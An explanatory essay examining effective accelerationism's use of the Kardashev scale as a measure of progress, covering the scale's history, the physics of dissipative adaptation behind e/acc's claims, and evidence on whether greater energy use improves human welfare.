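# The Kardashev scale as a measure of progress in effective accelerationism

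## What is the Kardashev scale, and how did e/acc adopt it?

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the Kardashev scale in 1964 to rank civilizations by the power they use. A Type I civilization commands energy on the scale of a planet, Type II on the scale of a star, and Type III on the scale of a galaxy. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022. Its adherents want faster technological growth, above all in artificial intelligence, and oppose most regulation of it. One of their stated goals is to "climb the Kardashev gradient", which means increasing the energy that humanity captures and uses.

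Most people who measure progress use income, health or life expectancy, and treat energy as one of the things needed to improve them. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who co-founded e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, defends energy itself as an objective measure, partly because he thinks nobody can game it. To judge that defence, readers need to know what the scale measures, because Kardashev created it for a different purpose.

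### A scale for finding signals

Kardashev presented the scale in 1964 at a radio astronomy conference in Byurakan, Soviet Armenia (Centauri Dreams, *Toward Kardashev Type I*, 2022). In his paper, *Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, he asked what astronomers on Earth could hope to pick up if other civilizations exist and broadcast by radio.

A civilization's power supply limits how far away others can detect its signals and how much they can learn from them. A signal sent in all directions weakens with the square of the distance, so reaching ten times as far at the same strength takes a hundred times the power. A stronger signal is also easier to distinguish from background noise and can carry more information each second.

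Kardashev sorted civilizations into three types by how much power they use. Type I was close to the level Earth had already reached, about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II uses the whole output of a star like the Sun, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III the output of a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. He calculated that if humanity's power use kept growing, it would match the Sun's output in about 3,200 years and the galaxy's in about 5,800. Both figures correspond to steady growth of 1 per cent a year.

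The rest of the paper advises astronomers. Kardashev expected that within two decades they could build antennas of 100,000 square metres, large enough to detect Types II and III. He recommended searching towards the centre of the galaxy and in neighbouring galaxies such as Andromeda. He also said that two recently discovered radio sources, CTA-21 and CTA-102, resembled what an artificial transmitter might look like, though CTA-102 turned out to be a quasar. A Type I civilization could do little in this scheme except listen. It might be nearly undetectable from afar, as Centauri Dreams points out, while the higher types could give off strong signals or build structures that a distant observer might see.

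The scale began as a guide to which civilizations we might detect. Kardashev assumed growth, but he did not argue that using more energy made a civilization a better place to live. He also did not always equate advancement with expansion. In a 1980 article, he defined a civilization by how it gathers and uses information to sustain itself. He suggested that a very advanced one might see no use in occupying more space and might instead try to discover new laws of nature, which he expected to take a great deal of energy.

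### What the numbers mean

Kardashev's types leave enormous gaps. Something like fourteen powers of ten separate his Type I from his Type II, and a civilization could grow for thousands of years without changing its label. The American astronomer Carl Sagan filled the gaps in the 1970s with a formula:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is the power a civilization uses, in watts, and log₁₀ P is the exponent to which one must raise 10 to get P. Sagan also rounded the thresholds and raised the first, putting Type I at 10¹⁶ watts, Type II at 10²⁶ and Type III at 10³⁶.

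Humanity today uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that number is 13.3, and subtracting 6 and then dividing by 10 gives a K of 0.73.

The scale is logarithmic, with each step of 0.1 representing a tenfold rise in power, so a score of 0.73 does not mean that a civilization is nearly three-quarters of the way to Type I. Going from 0.73 to 1 takes 2.7 such steps, which is a 500-fold increase. Even doubling the world's energy use would only move K from 0.73 to 0.76.

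People do not all mean the same thing by Type I. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon takes it to mean using as much power as reaches Earth in sunlight, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 17 times Sagan's threshold. The table shows where the different markers fall on the scale under Sagan's formula.

| Level of power use | Watts | K | Multiple of today's use |
|---|---|---|---|
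| Kardashev's Type I (Earth in the early 1960s) | 4 × 10¹² | 0.66 | 0.2 |
| Humanity today | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.73 | 1 |
| Sagan's Type I | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 | 500 |
| Verdon's Type I (all sunlight reaching Earth) | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 | 8,500 |
| Kardashev's Type II (the Sun's output) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Kardashev's Type III (the galaxy's output) | 4 × 10³⁷ | 3.16 | 2 × 10²⁴ |

Humanity passed Type I about sixty years ago by Kardashev's own definition. At 2 per cent growth a year, reaching it would take about 310 years by Sagan's definition and about 460 by Verdon's. None of these definitions is wrong, since the threshold is a matter of convention. But a movement that proposes to use the scale as a guide should say which definition it is using, because Type I may be behind us or several centuries ahead.

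Sagan also thought power alone was an incomplete measure, so he proposed a second scale, with letters from A to Z for the amount of information a civilization holds. He classed the humanity of 1973 as Type 0.7 H, though almost everyone who uses his formula today omits the letter.

### Energy as a yardstick before e/acc

The idea that energy measures progress comes from anthropology and predates the Kardashev scale. In his 1943 article *Energy and the Evolution of Culture*, the American anthropologist Leslie White proposed a law of cultural evolution. He argued that culture develops as people harness more energy per head each year, get better at using it, or both.

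White's law measures development by both energy use and efficiency, while the Kardashev scale measures only energy use. If a society learned to do everything it now does with half the fuel, White would count that as development, but its Kardashev rating would fall by 0.03 unless it found a use for the saved energy. White also counted energy per person, whereas the Kardashev scale counts the total. A country whose population doubles while energy use per person stays the same therefore rises on the Kardashev scale but not on White's measure.

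Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford, gave energy a central place in the index of social development he built for *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010) and defended in *The Measure of Civilization* (2013). Morris scores societies on four traits: energy capture per person, the size of their largest city, their capacity to make war, and their information technology. A society can earn up to 250 points on each, and the highest level in the year 2000 sets the maximum. For energy, he puts the foragers of the last Ice Age at around 4,000 kilocalories per person per day and the United States in 2000 at around 230,000. In watts, the unit the Kardashev scale uses, that is a rise from about 200 per person to about 11,000.

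Morris defines social development as a society's ability to get things done in the world. He warns that a high score on his index does not make people worthier or happier than their ancestors, and that it does not measure the moral or environmental harm done in achieving it. He separates measuring development from praising it, whereas the founders of e/acc arguably conflate the two.

### From a scale to a "gradient"

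Verdon worked on quantum computing and machine learning at Google before starting Extropic, which designs computing hardware based on thermodynamics. He ran the Beff Jezos account anonymously until *Forbes* identified him in 2023. The movement's other co-founder, known as @bayeslord, was still anonymous when Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the two had written its manifesto together. One of the founding texts also credits an "original post" to a writer called Swarthy.

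A 2022 post titled "What the F* is e/acc?", which Fridman reads from in the interview, refers to the Kardashev scale by name. The post sets out four goals. The first is to increase the energy humanity can harness, or "climb the Kardashev gradient", and the post names nuclear fission as the almost certain means in the short term. The other goals are human flourishing through population and economic growth, the creation of artificial general intelligence, and interplanetary and eventually interstellar travel.

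In calculus, a "gradient" points in the direction in which a quantity increases fastest. Engineers train neural networks by following gradients, so to someone with Verdon's background, climbing a gradient means optimizing. Kardashev had described where civilizations would end up if their energy use kept growing, and the e/acc post presents that growth as a goal for its readers.

Energy is one of the post's four goals, and the post does not say what to do if they conflict, for example if a policy raised energy use but did nothing for flourishing. The goals could be four separate aims, with energy useful for the other three, or energy could be the main measure and the others ways of raising it. The list fits both readings, so support for the second, stronger one has to come from elsewhere.

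E/acc's use of the scale comes mainly from *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a set of point-form notes that appeared on the Beff Jezos newsletter in July 2022. The notes don't mention Kardashev by name. They argue from physics that the universe favours forms of matter that capture more free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. The advice they draw from this resembles Kardashev's ideas. They advise civilization to seek energy beyond the planet and the solar system, because most free energy lies there, and to convert it "to utility at grander and grander scales".

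The notes never define "utility" or offer a way to measure it. Using watts as the measure would need further argument, since a power station that lights an empty stadium all night can capture as much energy as one that runs a hospital.

### The techno-optimist version

The best-known statement of similar ideas is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), who was outside the founding circle. He puts @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord first in a list of "patron saints" that also includes Adam Smith, Ada Lovelace and the fictional John Galt. Andreessen does not mention the Kardashev scale either, but he calls energy "the foundational engine of our civilization" and says that more of it means more people and better lives for everyone. He describes intelligence and energy as the cornerstone resources of growth, and wants to put them in a feedback loop and "drive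 them both to infinity".

He also argues that everyone's energy consumption should rise to the level of the developed world and then increase a thousandfold. He prefers to get that energy from nuclear fission now and fusion later.

Multiplying Morris's figure of 11 kilowatts for an American by a thousand, and then by eight billion people, gives about 9 × 10¹⁶ watts, or a K of 1.09. That much power is well above Sagan's threshold for Type I and about half of Verdon's. Andreessen also thinks the world's population could easily reach 50 billion, and at that size the same standard of living would take more than three times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Andreessen does not discuss where that heat would go. Even 9 × 10¹⁶ watts, released at the Earth's surface, would warm the planet far more than greenhouse gases have so far.

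Andreessen measures abundance by falling prices rather than energy, though his argument otherwise resembles the Kardashev gradient. Each time a price falls, he argues, everyone who buys the good gets the equivalent of a raise. He defines technology as a way "to make more with less", and he quotes the designer Buckminster Fuller's prediction that people will do more and more with less and less until they can do everything with nothing. A civilization that reached that limit would use no energy, so it would fall below the lowest level of Kardashev's scale.

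Whether progress is measured by falling prices or by energy capture matters for lighting, one of Andreessen's examples of a problem that technology solved. An LED bulb gives the same light as a filament bulb for around a sixth of the electricity. This counts as progress when measured by falling prices, because light has become cheaper, but it is a small step backwards when measured by energy capture.

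Andreessen believes that human wants are infinite, so he could reply that people who save money on light will spend it on something else that takes energy. Cheap light may also lead people to use much more light. If so, efficiency and total energy use will rise together over the long run, and Andreessen's price test will usually agree with the Kardashev scale. That forecast may well be right, but the two measures are still different. If LED bulbs spread and total energy use stayed flat, there would be a gain by the price test but none on the Kardashev scale. Elsewhere in the manifesto, Andreessen says that the use of natural resources has "sharp limits" and that technology is the only perpetual source of growth, which suggests that he values energy for what it makes cheap. That position is more ordinary than the one in the e/acc post and easier to defend.

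### The scale in a licence application

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as solar-powered data centers. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it wanted to meet AI-driven growth in demand for data. It also called the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The FCC's public notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), repeats the phrase and explains the Kardashev scale in a footnote that cites the 1964 paper.

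The FCC granted SpaceX's application on 25 November. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual deadlines for launching satellites. According to Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company must launch one satellite by November 2033, half of them by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040. The approval is conditional. The Rundown AI's *FCC clears up to 1 million SpaceX AI satellites amid crowding concerns* (2026) notes worries about crowded orbits, debris and interference with astronomy.

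SpaceX and e/acc both treat reaching a higher Kardashev type as a goal, but this doesn't make SpaceX an e/acc company. Astronomers and science-fiction readers have known the scale for decades, and anyone planning to collect sunlight in space might use it.

If each satellite generated a full megawatt, several times what the International Space Station's solar arrays produce, a million of them would supply 10¹² watts. That is about a twentieth of what humanity uses now, and it would raise K from 0.730 to 0.732. Phillips (2026) reports in *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX's IPO Documents* that the company's filing for a public share offering also names Type II as a goal and describes factories on the Moon that would support a petawatt-scale constellation of AI satellites. The company acknowledges in the filing that the plan relies on technologies that do not yet exist. A petawatt is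 10¹⁵ watts, or fifty times humanity's present use, and the Sun puts out about 400 billion petawatts.

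## Do the laws of physics favour civilizations that use more energy?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon said that by the laws of physics the future is going to be "better and grander", at least statistically. The reasoning behind this is in the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, and it comes down to four steps:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside rearranges itself to capture more free energy, which helps it to persist and to make copies of itself.
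2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.
3. Life, intelligence and capitalism are all cases of this process, working at different scales.
4. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and help the process along.

Physicists accept the equation this argument relies on. Jeremy England published the hypothesis in step 1, known as dissipative adaptation, while he was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But the equation and the hypothesis both support much weaker conclusions than the founders of e/acc need.

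### Forwards and backwards

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit the visible state of a system. Milk spread through a cup of coffee can be arranged in far more ways than milk in a single drop, so mixing raises the entropy. The entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from small fluctuations. A living thing stays orderly by taking in free energy as food or sunlight and giving off heat, which raises the entropy of its surroundings by more than enough to offset the order it maintains.

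Molecules obey the same laws of motion whether one plays the film forwards or backwards, and yet milk mixes and never unmixes. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks put a number on the difference:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

P(forward) is the probability that a system follows a particular path, and P(reverse) is the probability that it retraces that path exactly when any outside forces also run backwards. ΔS is the total entropy that the system and its surroundings gain along the way, and k is Boltzmann's constant. If a process produces 10 k of entropy, the forward path is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the reverse. A cup of coffee cooling on a desk produces roughly 10²⁴ k, which makes the reverse so unlikely that nobody has seen a cup reheat itself.

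All this concerns a process and the same process run backwards. Step 2 is about which of several different futures is likeliest, and that also depends on where a system starts and how easily it can get anywhere else. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, separate the two influences by writing the rate of any jump between two states as

rate = ψ × e^(s/2)

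Here s is the entropy that the jump releases into the surroundings, in units of k, and ψ measures how easily the system passes between the two states in either direction. Reversing the jump flips the sign of s but doesn't change ψ, so dividing the forward rate by the reverse rate cancels ψ and leaves e^s, in line with Crooks's equation. ψ does not cancel when we divide the rates of two different jumps from the same starting point.

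Suppose one jump releases 10 k and another releases 20 k. If both are equally accessible, the more dissipative jump happens e^5, or about 148, times as often, so the phrase "exponentially favors" is partly justified. But if the more dissipative jump is a million times less accessible, the less dissipative one happens about 6,700 times as often.

Differences in accessibility can be enormous. A log in a woodshed would produce a lot of entropy if it burned, and it has enough oxygen to do so, but it can sit there for decades because almost none of its molecules have enough energy to start the reaction. The exponential advantage holds when other things are equal, which they hardly ever are between two possible futures for civilization.

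### What England showed, and what he proposed

England began with a limit on how cheaply anything can copy itself. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived a minimum for the entropy that a replicator produces each time it makes a copy:

ΔS/k ≥ ln(g/δ)

In this formula, g is the rate at which replicators copy themselves, and δ is the rate at which copies revert to their ingredients. By Crooks's reasoning, a replicator that forms quickly and rarely reverts must produce more entropy, because the process is more irreversible. In the preprint *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), England considered an RNA molecule that doubles its numbers in an hour and has a half-life of four years. Four years is about 35,000 hours, and the natural logarithm of 35,000 is 10.5, so each copy has to produce at least 10.5 k of entropy. DNA is far more durable, so a DNA molecule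 that copied itself as fast would have to produce about 26 k, more than the same copying reaction could supply.

England's bound sets the minimum heat that a replicator must give off when it copies itself. It does not imply that one that gives off more will do better. His own example, the gut bacterium *E. coli*, is fairly efficient. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* reports his calculation that it gives off at most about six times the minimum heat when it divides.

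Other physicists disagree about how much the bound means. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's underlying relation by a different method and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. One consequence, in his view, is that a replicator that dissipates more heat can potentially grow faster. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the framework but thinks England misapplied it. The reverse of bacterial growth would be a bacterium turning back into sugar and oxygen, but real bacteria die by breaking down into waste, a separate process with its own thermodynamics. No universal law therefore connects how fast they die with how much entropy they produce in growing.

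Kolchinsky calculates the limit using the real death rate anyway. About 1 in 2,000 *E. coli* cells die per generation, which gives a minimum of 7.6 k of entropy per division. The cell actually produces about 3.3 × 10¹¹ k, tens of billions of times the minimum. A limit that loose is almost useless for understanding bacteria, and it would probably be of little use for understanding civilizations.

E/acc relies on a later hypothesis, from *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (England, 2015), about a clump of particles that an outside source keeps driving. Occasionally the clump takes a shape that absorbs energy unusually well. The energy carries it over a barrier into a new arrangement and then leaks away as heat. Because that energy is no longer available to carry the clump back, the change tends to last. Over time the clump drifts towards shapes with a history of absorbing and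 dissipating energy.

England got this result by comparing outcomes that have the same energy and are equally easy to reach, which sets aside the differences in accessibility that keep the log from burning. He acknowledged this, and called the idea that a large system has a vast and diverse set of such outcomes a speculative hypothesis that would need testing in particular systems. An earlier paper from his group, *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), had treated dissipation as one of several competing pressures, alongside a tendency to fall to lower internal energy.

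England also warned that a structure that has absorbed a lot of energy may not keep absorbing it. A wine glass can resonate with a loud note until it shatters, and the shards hardly resonate. This matters for e/acc because the Kardashev scale measures the power a civilization is using now. A civilization that captured a vast amount of energy and then destroyed itself with it would fit England's hypothesis about as well as one that kept growing.

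There is some evidence that dissipative adaptation happens. England cites an experiment in which 40 electrically conducting beads, placed in oil under a high voltage, tended to arrange themselves into branching structures that dissipated energy faster. Horowitz and England (2017), in *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks*, looked for the effect in a computer simulation. They connected many chemicals by random reactions and set up the environment so that only rare combinations of concentrations could draw on strong sources of energy. Over long periods, the mixtures tended towards states finely tuned to extremes of what the environment could supply. This result is striking for a random network, but the researchers designed the environment, and the simulation leaves open how common the effect is elsewhere.

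### From bacteria to markets

Step 3 extends the process from particles to living things and then to whole economies. A result in biology helps e/acc. *Closed ecosystems extract energy through self-organized nutrient cycles* (Goyal et al., 2023) modelled communities of species that recycle nutrients while each species takes as much energy as it can. Sufficiently diverse communities almost always sustained themselves and extracted close to the maximum possible energy, about a hundred times as much as random collections of species did. They did this without central coordination, as e/acc's founders like to say markets do. However, the model concerns how well a community extracts the energy available to it, and a community can do that very well without seeking a larger supply.

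Using more energy can also make living things work less well. Baiesi and Maes modelled kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo around inside cells and runs on a fuel molecule called ATP. As they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar, the motor's dissipation kept rising, but its efficiency peaked at around 3.5 millimolar and then declined. In a standard model of a chemical oscillator, used to imitate a body clock, the rhythm was most regular at an intermediate rate of dissipation. These examples rule out a general law that more dissipation is better, though they don't show that dissipation is generally bad for life. Natural selection acts on how well an organism survives and reproduces. Fish that moved into dark caves, for example, lost their eyes, probably in part because eyes use a lot of energy.

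Something similar holds for firms, which compete for profit and pay for their energy. A smelter that makes the same aluminium with less electricity can undercut its rivals. Total energy use may still rise, as with cheap lighting, but that depends on prices and demand, and Crooks's equation doesn't help to predict it. Any evidence that capitalism pushes energy use upwards will therefore have to come from economics.

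### Entropy or utility?

The argument also switches from entropy to utility. In step 2, the favoured futures are those in which matter turns free energy into entropy. But when *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* discusses the "will of the universe", civilizations turn free energy into "utility" instead. Producing more entropy doesn't imply producing more utility. A tank of diesel produces about the same entropy whether it burns in an open pit or in an ambulance's engine, but it is far more useful in the ambulance.

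Entropy alone cannot be what e/acc values, since black holes make far more of it than civilizations do. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2009) puts the entropy of the observable universe at about 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ k and finds that supermassive black holes, the giant ones at the centres of galaxies, contribute the most. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (2024) still ranks them far ahead of the smaller black holes that dying stars leave behind. *Replacing Anthropy with entropy* (2008) estimates that matter falling into black holes also produces vastly more new entropy than any other known source.

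If the goal were to maximize entropy, the best use of the Earth would be to drop it into a black hole. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so adding the Earth to the one at the centre of the Milky Way would create about 3 × 10⁷⁸ k of entropy. Humanity's present energy use creates about 1.6 × 10⁴¹ k a year, once all the energy has turned into heat, and would take more than 10³⁷ years to create as much.

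Verdon obviously doesn't want that. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he talks about how precious consciousness is and calls life a "beautiful state of matter", so he could say that he values life and that entropy is only its byproduct. Valuing life is sensible, but the exponential in Crooks's equation applies to entropy, which can be produced in large amounts without any life.

He also told Fridman that people are far more efficient at producing heat than a rock of similar mass. That depends on where the rock is. A dark one in full noon sun turns perhaps 70 watts of light into heat, while a resting person gives off about 100. A dark desert also turns sunlight into heat, whether or not anybody lives there. If engineers covered it with solar panels to power a hospital, the energy would do something useful first, but it would still end up as heat and produce about the same total entropy. A civilization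 that reached Verdon's version of Type I by capturing all the sunlight that falls on Earth would produce hardly more entropy than a planet of bare black rock at the same temperature.

### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the argument from physics had worked, and high-energy civilizations were the most likely outcome, it would take a further argument to show that people should want them. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morality tend to move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Facts matter to moral arguments, but a conclusion about what to do also needs a premise about what is good or worth doing.

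Verdon says the process of adaptation that produced us "is good and we should keep it going", and adds that we have a kind of responsibility to extend life beyond Earth because the process brought us here. This reason is weak, because the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs also helped to bring us here, and that doesn't oblige us to cause another impact.

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, responded to a similar argument in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. Some of his contemporaries thought that because evolution had produced humanity through struggle, society should let the struggle continue. Huxley replied that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. He also thought the word "fittest" misled people because it sounds like "best" but only means best suited to the conditions. He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere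 cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens. He thought a society makes moral progress by resisting the evolutionary struggle, and he would have said the same about a "will of the universe".

England has objected before to people drawing large conclusions from his physics. In Dan Brown's novel *Origin* (2017), a billionaire futurist uses the theory of a fictional Jeremy England to argue that science has made God unnecessary. The real England responded with a newspaper article titled *Dan Brown Can't Cite Me to Disprove God*.

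In one of his two replies, Verdon compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people have to obey whether they believe in it or not. He was responding to Fridman's suggestion to be wary of any equation that claims to sum up human civilization. Verdon is right that people have to obey gravity, but pilots and mountaineers obey it even as they climb, so having to obey it doesn't mean people should go down. The second law constrains civilizations in the same way, and one that halved its energy use would obey it as fully as one that doubled it.

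His other reply is that the claim is statistical. We are not on "stiff rails", he says, and the physics only describes a distribution of likely futures. This is a fair correction to anyone who reads e/acc as a doctrine of fate, but an outcome isn't worth aiming for just because it is likely, or even certain. Most new businesses eventually close, for example, but founders don't make closing their goal.

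Appealing to physics also creates a dilemma for e/acc. If growth is inevitable, nobody needs to advocate it, but if it depends on what people decide, they need a reason to choose it other than that it is likely.

Verdon might try to take a position between these options. He believes that optimism makes a good future more likely, so the movement could be part of how the likely future comes about. This is coherent. Most people will almost certainly eat tomorrow, and they will do it by deciding to. But they will decide to eat because they are hungry or like food, and e/acc needs to offer a comparable reason to act.

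"Grow or die", another of his lines from the podcast, looks more promising. Nearly everyone wants to survive, so if growth were the only way to survive, the gap between "is" and "ought" would be easy to close. But this is now a claim about dangers and competitors, and it is not true in general. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 400 million years without noticeably increasing their energy use. Civilizations may be different, but showing that would take evidence about them, including about the new dangers that growth might bring.

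Perhaps the best way to rescue the argument is to drop the appeal to the will of the universe. Someone could hold that growth is good because it gives people longer and freer lives, and use physics only to find out whether more growth is possible. A great deal more is possible, since humanity uses only a minute fraction of the Sun's output and no law of thermodynamics forbids collecting far more. Energy would then matter for its effects on people's lives, which can be checked. Much of what Verdon says about flourishing fits this version, and it is a respectable position. But it means giving up the idea that people who want to slow down are defying the laws of physics, since a civilization that used less energy would be just as feasible.

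## Does using more energy mean that people are better off?

Verdon prefers energy to pleasure as a measure of progress because he thinks counting pleasure leads people astray. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he contrasted e/acc with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He described effective altruists as counting "hedons", or units of pleasure. In his view, this might lead them to devote themselves to the pain of farmed shrimp, which he considers unproductive. It could also lead to "wireheading", which means stimulating pleasure directly, for example with a brain implant or, he thinks, by scrolling through TikTok forever. He expects that people would feel good for a while and then decay.

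He thinks money is no better, because the value of a currency keeps changing. He says energy is an objective physical quantity that "cannot be gamed", but in the same answer he makes the weaker claim that "there's not many ways to game it".

Verdon relies on the ideas that energy is easy to measure and that it tracks what matters. The first doesn't imply the second. Anyone could measure the total weight of a country's population quite accurately, but that wouldn't show whether its people were better off.

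Verdon is mostly right that energy is easy to measure. A joule is the same now as it was in 1900, whereas economists have to adjust dollars for inflation and disagree about how to do it. But people still have to agree on what counts as using energy. A coal power station releases about 2.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity it makes, and statisticians count the heat. For solar panels, some count only the electricity, while others count the heat a coal station would have released to make it. If a country replaced all its coal power with solar and generated the same amount of electricity, the energy it used for power would fall by 60 per cent under the first convention and stay the same under the second. Verdon could pick one convention and stick to it, but it is harder to establish whether the resulting number has much to do with how people's lives go.

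### Where energy and welfare rise together

Among poor countries, energy use is closely tied to how well off people are. The Energy for Growth Hub, a think tank that works on energy in poorer countries, finds that every country with an income above $30,000 per person uses at least 4,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per person each year, an average of about 460 watts. People in high-income countries use 67 times as much electricity as people in low-income ones. *Killer graphic shows why high-income low-energy countries don’t exist*, by the group's founder, Todd Moss, gives an r² of 0.83 between electricity use and income, which means that differences in one statistically account for 83 per cent of the differences in the other. Romania, which only just qualifies as high-income, uses the least electricity per person of any high-income country, at 2,845 kilowatt-hours a year.

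Electricity is only part of the energy people use, but total energy shows a similar pattern. Visualizing Energy's *What is the relationship between energy use and economic output?* compares 178 countries and describes how India and China used more energy per person as they grew richer.

Moss and the Hub both say that the correlation doesn't show which causes which. Rich people buy more cars and air conditioners, so some energy use results from being rich. But some of the causation must run the other way, since a clinic without reliable power can't keep its vaccines cold. For a country where many people still cook over wood fires, energy use is a good proxy (a measurable stand-in) for how well off people are, which is harder to measure.

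### Where the gains level off

The relationship between energy use and well-being is much weaker among countries that already use a lot of energy. In *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), Rob Jackson of Stanford and his colleagues compared energy use in 140 countries between 1971 and 2018 with nine measures of well-being, including life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness, food supply and access to sanitation. They tried to separate the energy that improves people's lives from energy that countries waste or use for other purposes, such as trade.

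*Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* (Stanford University, 2022) reports that most measures of well-being improved steeply as energy use rose, then peaked somewhere between 10 and 75 gigajoules per person per year, or about 300 to 2,400 watts. The world average in 2018 was 79 gigajoules, and the American average was 284, or about 9,000 watts. Air quality was the exception, improving up to 125 gigajoules. The researchers concluded that sharing today's energy equally could in principle bring everyone close to the health and happiness of the most prosperous countries.

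Some countries do much better than their energy use would suggest. Jackson's team lists ten, including Albania, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka as well as Denmark and Finland. The United States does worse than its energy use would suggest. It is among the top ten countries for GDP per person but 40th for life expectancy and 47th for infant mortality, according to Visualizing Energy's *Does more energy use lead to greater life satisfaction?*

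Supporters of e/acc have some good replies to this. Several of the nine measures have a ceiling. No country can give more than 100 per cent of its people access to electricity, so that measure would level off even if extra energy kept helping in other ways. Countries that use little energy also benefit from drugs and phones developed in high-energy countries. And the data cover only levels of energy use that countries have already reached. A comparison of nations in 1750 could not have shown the later benefits of electricity, such as powering hospital scanners.

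The study is strong evidence that Americans would gain little health or happiness from using twice as much energy in the ways they use it now. We can learn little from it about what people could do with a thousand times as much.

### Growing on the same energy

Some rich economies have kept growing without using more energy. Our World in Data shows that Sweden's GDP per person has risen substantially since 1995 while its energy use per person has barely changed. In Britain, Germany, Denmark and Switzerland, energy use has stayed flat or fallen. This may be partly because these countries now import goods they used to make, so the energy is counted in another country's figures. World energy use has kept rising, from about 6,000 terawatt-hours a year in 1800 to 180,000 in 2022, a thirtyfold increase, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024).

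In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons explained how greater efficiency can increase energy use. More efficient steam engines made steam power cheaper, so people installed engines in places where they had never been worth the money, and Britain's coal use rose. If efficiency always worked this way, as it may have with cheap lighting, efficiency gains would count as progress by Verdon's measure.

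Greater efficiency sometimes leads people to use more energy, but this depends on how much more they want of what the energy provides. A family that buys a more efficient fridge doesn't usually buy extra fridges. When demand is nearly met, most of the energy saving remains, and the family is better off while using less energy.

### How to game it

In September 2023 a blogger called ckalitin described climbing the Kardashev scale as a moral imperative and told readers to help by running the air conditioning when nobody is home, leaving the televisions and lights on all day, and keeping the stove burning. "Damn the efficiency," ckalitin wrote, because "the Kardashev scale only measures production!" The post, which ckalitin calls a late-night first attempt at blogging, may be partly in jest, but its reasoning is that wasted energy adds to demand, which encourages companies to build more power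 stations.

Wasted energy also raises a civilisation's position on the Kardashev scale. A one-kilowatt heater left on in an empty room adds two-fifths of an average person's entire energy use to humanity's total. Its owner pays for the electricity but gets no benefit, and the companies that build the extra power stations use steel and labour that could have gone into something people wanted.

An objective measure can still make a bad target. Weight is as objective as energy, but in 1959 Nikita Khrushchev complained that Soviet factories were making chandeliers as heavy as they could because planners had set their targets in tonnes. The factories did this without falsifying any weights. GDP has well-known faults too, but most of what it counts is at least something that somebody chose to pay for.

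High energy use doesn't rule out wireheading. A billion people lying in pods with electrodes in their brains could use a great deal of power. Verdon would probably reply that such a society would decay and its energy use would eventually fall, and that only a healthy civilization can keep increasing its energy use for centuries. This is a reasonable defence of energy use as a very long-run indicator, but it is much less help in choosing between policies now, when wasted and well-used energy look the same in the statistics.

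### AI as a test case

AI has advanced quickly enough that a good measure of technological progress ought to reflect it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest site, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts as of November, followed by Colossus 2 at 946. These figures are the capacity of the computing hardware, excluding cooling, and a site doesn't always run at full power. At full power, New Carlisle's computers would use more electricity than the city of San Diego, but this is only about 0.005 per cent of the power humanity uses and would raise K by about 0.000002.

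Even within AI, measuring power misses much of the improvement. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI's electrical power rose less than tenfold, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while its computing capacity rose about 17-fold. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster largely because newer chips are better at this kind of work.

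People's use of AI can change even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. No one could have inferred that rise from the world's energy use over the same four months.

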